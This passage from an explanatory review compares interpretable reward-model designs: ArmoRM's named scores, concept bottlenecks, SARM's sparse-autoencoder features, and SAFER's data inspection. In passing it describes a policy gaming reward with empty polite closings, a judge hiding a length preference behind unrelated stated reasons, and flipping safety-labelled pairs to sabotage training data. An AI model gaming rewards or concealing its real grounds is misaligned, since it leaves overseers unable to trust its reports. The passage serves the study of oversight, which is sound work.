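Wang and colleagues choose each λ so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The overall length penalty is then Σ gateᵢ × λᵢ, which changes with the prompt and can't be seen from the gate's weights alone. Even if the correlation is zero over the whole dataset, the score can still favour long answers for one kind of prompt and short answers for another.

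ArmoRM's named scores did not come with lower accuracy. It scored 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the scalar model it was built from. However, its gate learned from ten further preference datasets, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the design from that of the extra data. The main burden was obtaining the ratings.

### Does a "helpfulness" score measure helpfulness?

ArmoRM has two helpfulness scores, one based on ratings by about 200 human annotators in the United States and the other on ratings by GPT-4, which had different instructions. Wang and colleagues sensibly kept them separate, so each score predicts what its own raters called helpful. At least four of the 19 scores, such as "argilla-overall-quality", aren't named for a particular quality. If the gate puts most of its weight on those, an operator learns little more than they would from a scalar model.

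The test is similar to Fan and Yoon's deletions, but it must also include additions. Removing the one step a user needs from an otherwise unchanged answer should lower the helpfulness score, and adding three polite but empty sentences should not raise it. The other scores should mostly stay the same, or at least change for a reason someone can state. The two helpfulness scores should also agree with each other more closely than either agrees with verbosity.

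For each of four kinds of answer pair (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity), Nadaf listed the ten components that contribute most directly to the reward. Any two of ArmoRM's lists shared six to eight components, compared with nine or ten in an ordinary scalar model. This is only weak evidence that ArmoRM processes these qualities more separately, because direct contributions were a poor guide to causes in both models. Even if it does process them more separately, its labels for them could still be wrong.

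*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) criticises ArmoRM for its untested individual scores, repeated concepts, uneven ratings, and use of a model that had already been trained on the same preferences. The paper instead proposes a concept bottleneck, a model in which the answer can affect the reward only through a set of named concepts. It uses ten concepts, including helpfulness, truthfulness and readability, and a gate again sets their weights from the prompt.

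To save on labels, this model selects the questions it wants answered, such as "which of these two answers is more truthful?" The best selection rule favours questions on which plausible versions of the model disagree:

information gain = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the predictions

The paper prints the two terms the other way round, presumably by mistake. If four versions give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 of being more truthful, their average is 0.5, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Each version alone has only 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If all four gave 0.5, the gain would be zero, because their predictions would be identical and a label would not show which version was right.

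This rule improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than random selection did, while accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same. Laguna and colleagues present this as an advantage. But if concept scores can get better or worse without changing preference accuracy, a good result on a preference benchmark is weak evidence that a "truthfulness" score measures truthfulness.

The experimental setup was favourable in two ways. A judge based on GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the concept labels, and Laguna and colleagues calculated the overall preferences as a weighted sum of those same labels. Ten concepts were therefore enough to explain every preference, which may not be true of human choices.

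A bottleneck can also leak. The model is trained on the preference and concept objectives together, so a "readability" score might come to carry information about length if that helps predict the preferred answer. ArmoRM avoids this problem because its developers fixed the scores before training the gate.

### SARM: a sum over sparse features

Named scores require someone to choose the names and collect labels first. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to convert a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuild the activations from that list. Only a few features can be non-zero at once, and researchers hope each one will represent a single recognisable idea. They name the features after training.

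Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put such a network inside a reward model called SARM. They keep the lower half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and take the activations at the last token of the answer. The autoencoder turns these 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active. The reward is

reward = Σ featureᵢ × weightᵢ

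If a feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.0008, it adds exactly 0.0024. The weights are the same for every prompt.

Training has two steps. The autoencoder first learns from about 50 million passages of general text, using the last token of each sentence. Zhang and colleagues then freeze its encoder and train the Llama layers below it, together with the weights, on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs, so no one has to rate separate qualities. But the second step changes the activations that reach the encoder, and nothing in its objective keeps the features as distinct as they were.

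GPT-4o names each feature by reading texts that activate it in the finished model and describing what they have in common. Some published examples fit their feature's name better than others. A feature named for harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and its examples include tips on deleting evidence of a theft. The feature "Ethical considerations" has a positive weight, and one of its examples is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If this feature responds to polite closing lines, a policy could earn reward by ending every answer with one. A sentence about reusable code appears as an example of both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice".

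*SparseRM* (2025), a related design, shows similar variety. Of the ten most prominent features behind its preferences on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, it counts four as directly about whether a statement is correct.

SARM scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 66.5% for ArmoRM, 72.3% for GPT-4.1 and 71.8% for a full-size Skywork scalar model. These models are now old, but the result suggests that a reward built from sparse features need not be less accurate. About 70% of SARM's lead over Skywork comes from one of the six categories, Ties, which covers questions with several equally good answers. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score fell to 68.4%. A more informative control would have been the same half of Llama with an ordinary linear layer on top. The SARM versions built on a smaller Llama scored only 62.5% and 64.2%.

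### Changing a preference by changing a weight

To test whether they could control the rewards, Zhang and colleagues found the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while rewards for all other answers hardly changed.

Part of this follows from the formula. Changing one weight alters the reward by the feature's activation times the change in weight, so an answer that doesn't activate the feature keeps its old reward. The experiment therefore tests where the feature is active. "All other answers" also combined the rejected answers to the safety prompts with answers to all the other prompts, so a rise in the rejected answers' rewards might not have been visible. Zhang and colleagues compare distributions of rewards, so it isn't clear that the adjusted model chose the safe answer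 more often.

Steering usually changes a model's activations. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) warns that this can disturb unrelated features and push outputs in different directions in different contexts. Adjusting SARM's weights avoids these side effects in the reward model because the weights act after the activations are computed, but a policy trained on the new rewards might still show them. *SteerRM* (2026) uses a third method, which suppresses formatting-related features in existing reward models without retraining them.

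In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used sparse features to inspect preference data. They attached an autoencoder to small scalar reward models, looked for features much more active in either the chosen or the rejected answers, and kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as clearly about safety. They then used these features to give every training pair a safety score.

When they reversed the labels of the 5% of pairs with the highest scores and trained a new 1-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on safety questions fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on chat rose slightly. Reversing a random 5% left safety accuracy at 92.8%. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised safety accuracy to 94.2%. So the features pick out pairs that teach a reward model about safety, which helps with either cleaning the data or sabotaging it. The features are less useful for explaining a single reward,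 because Shi and colleagues' models don't compute the reward from them.

### Compared with a free-form trace

| Design | What the operator sees | How the reward is formed | Main cost | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form trace | A page or paragraph of reasons | A program copies the verdict | Hundreds of tokens per answer | Whether the reasons produced the verdict |
| Rubric | A pass or fail for each criterion | A weighted sum, or one overall rating | Writing criteria, and a call for each check | Why an answer passed, and any quality the rubric omits |
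| Named scores | Ten to 19 scores and their weights | A weighted sum, with weights set by the prompt | Ratings or comparisons for each quality | What each score responds to, and why the gate chose its weights |
| Sparse features | Up to 192 active features and their weights | A weighted sum with fixed weights | Training the autoencoder and naming its features | What a feature really responds to, and why it was active |

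A trace can mention any fault, including one that no one thought to put in a rubric. An exact sum is limited to its listed parts, but it shows how much each part contributed to the reward, which a trace leaves uncertain. If the sum lists the cooking-time check as adding 0.5 to answer A's reward, the check added 0.5, because the last step consists only of adding the listed parts. The sum doesn't explain the earlier steps, such as why the judge passed that check or what made a feature active.

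If the judge that secretly prefers short answers but writes about runny yolks used a rubric, the preference would have to act through the checks, perhaps by making the judge more lenient about cooking times when an answer is brief. An operator could find that by comparing pass rates for short and long answers with the same cooking time. In ArmoRM, the preference might be part of a correctness score. In SARM, it might have its own feature, which would be the easiest case to spot, provided that GPT-4o named it "short answers" and not "clear advice". An operator could easily test for a false name by adding a few sentences to answer A, without changing what it says about the eggs, and checking whether "clear advice" switches off.
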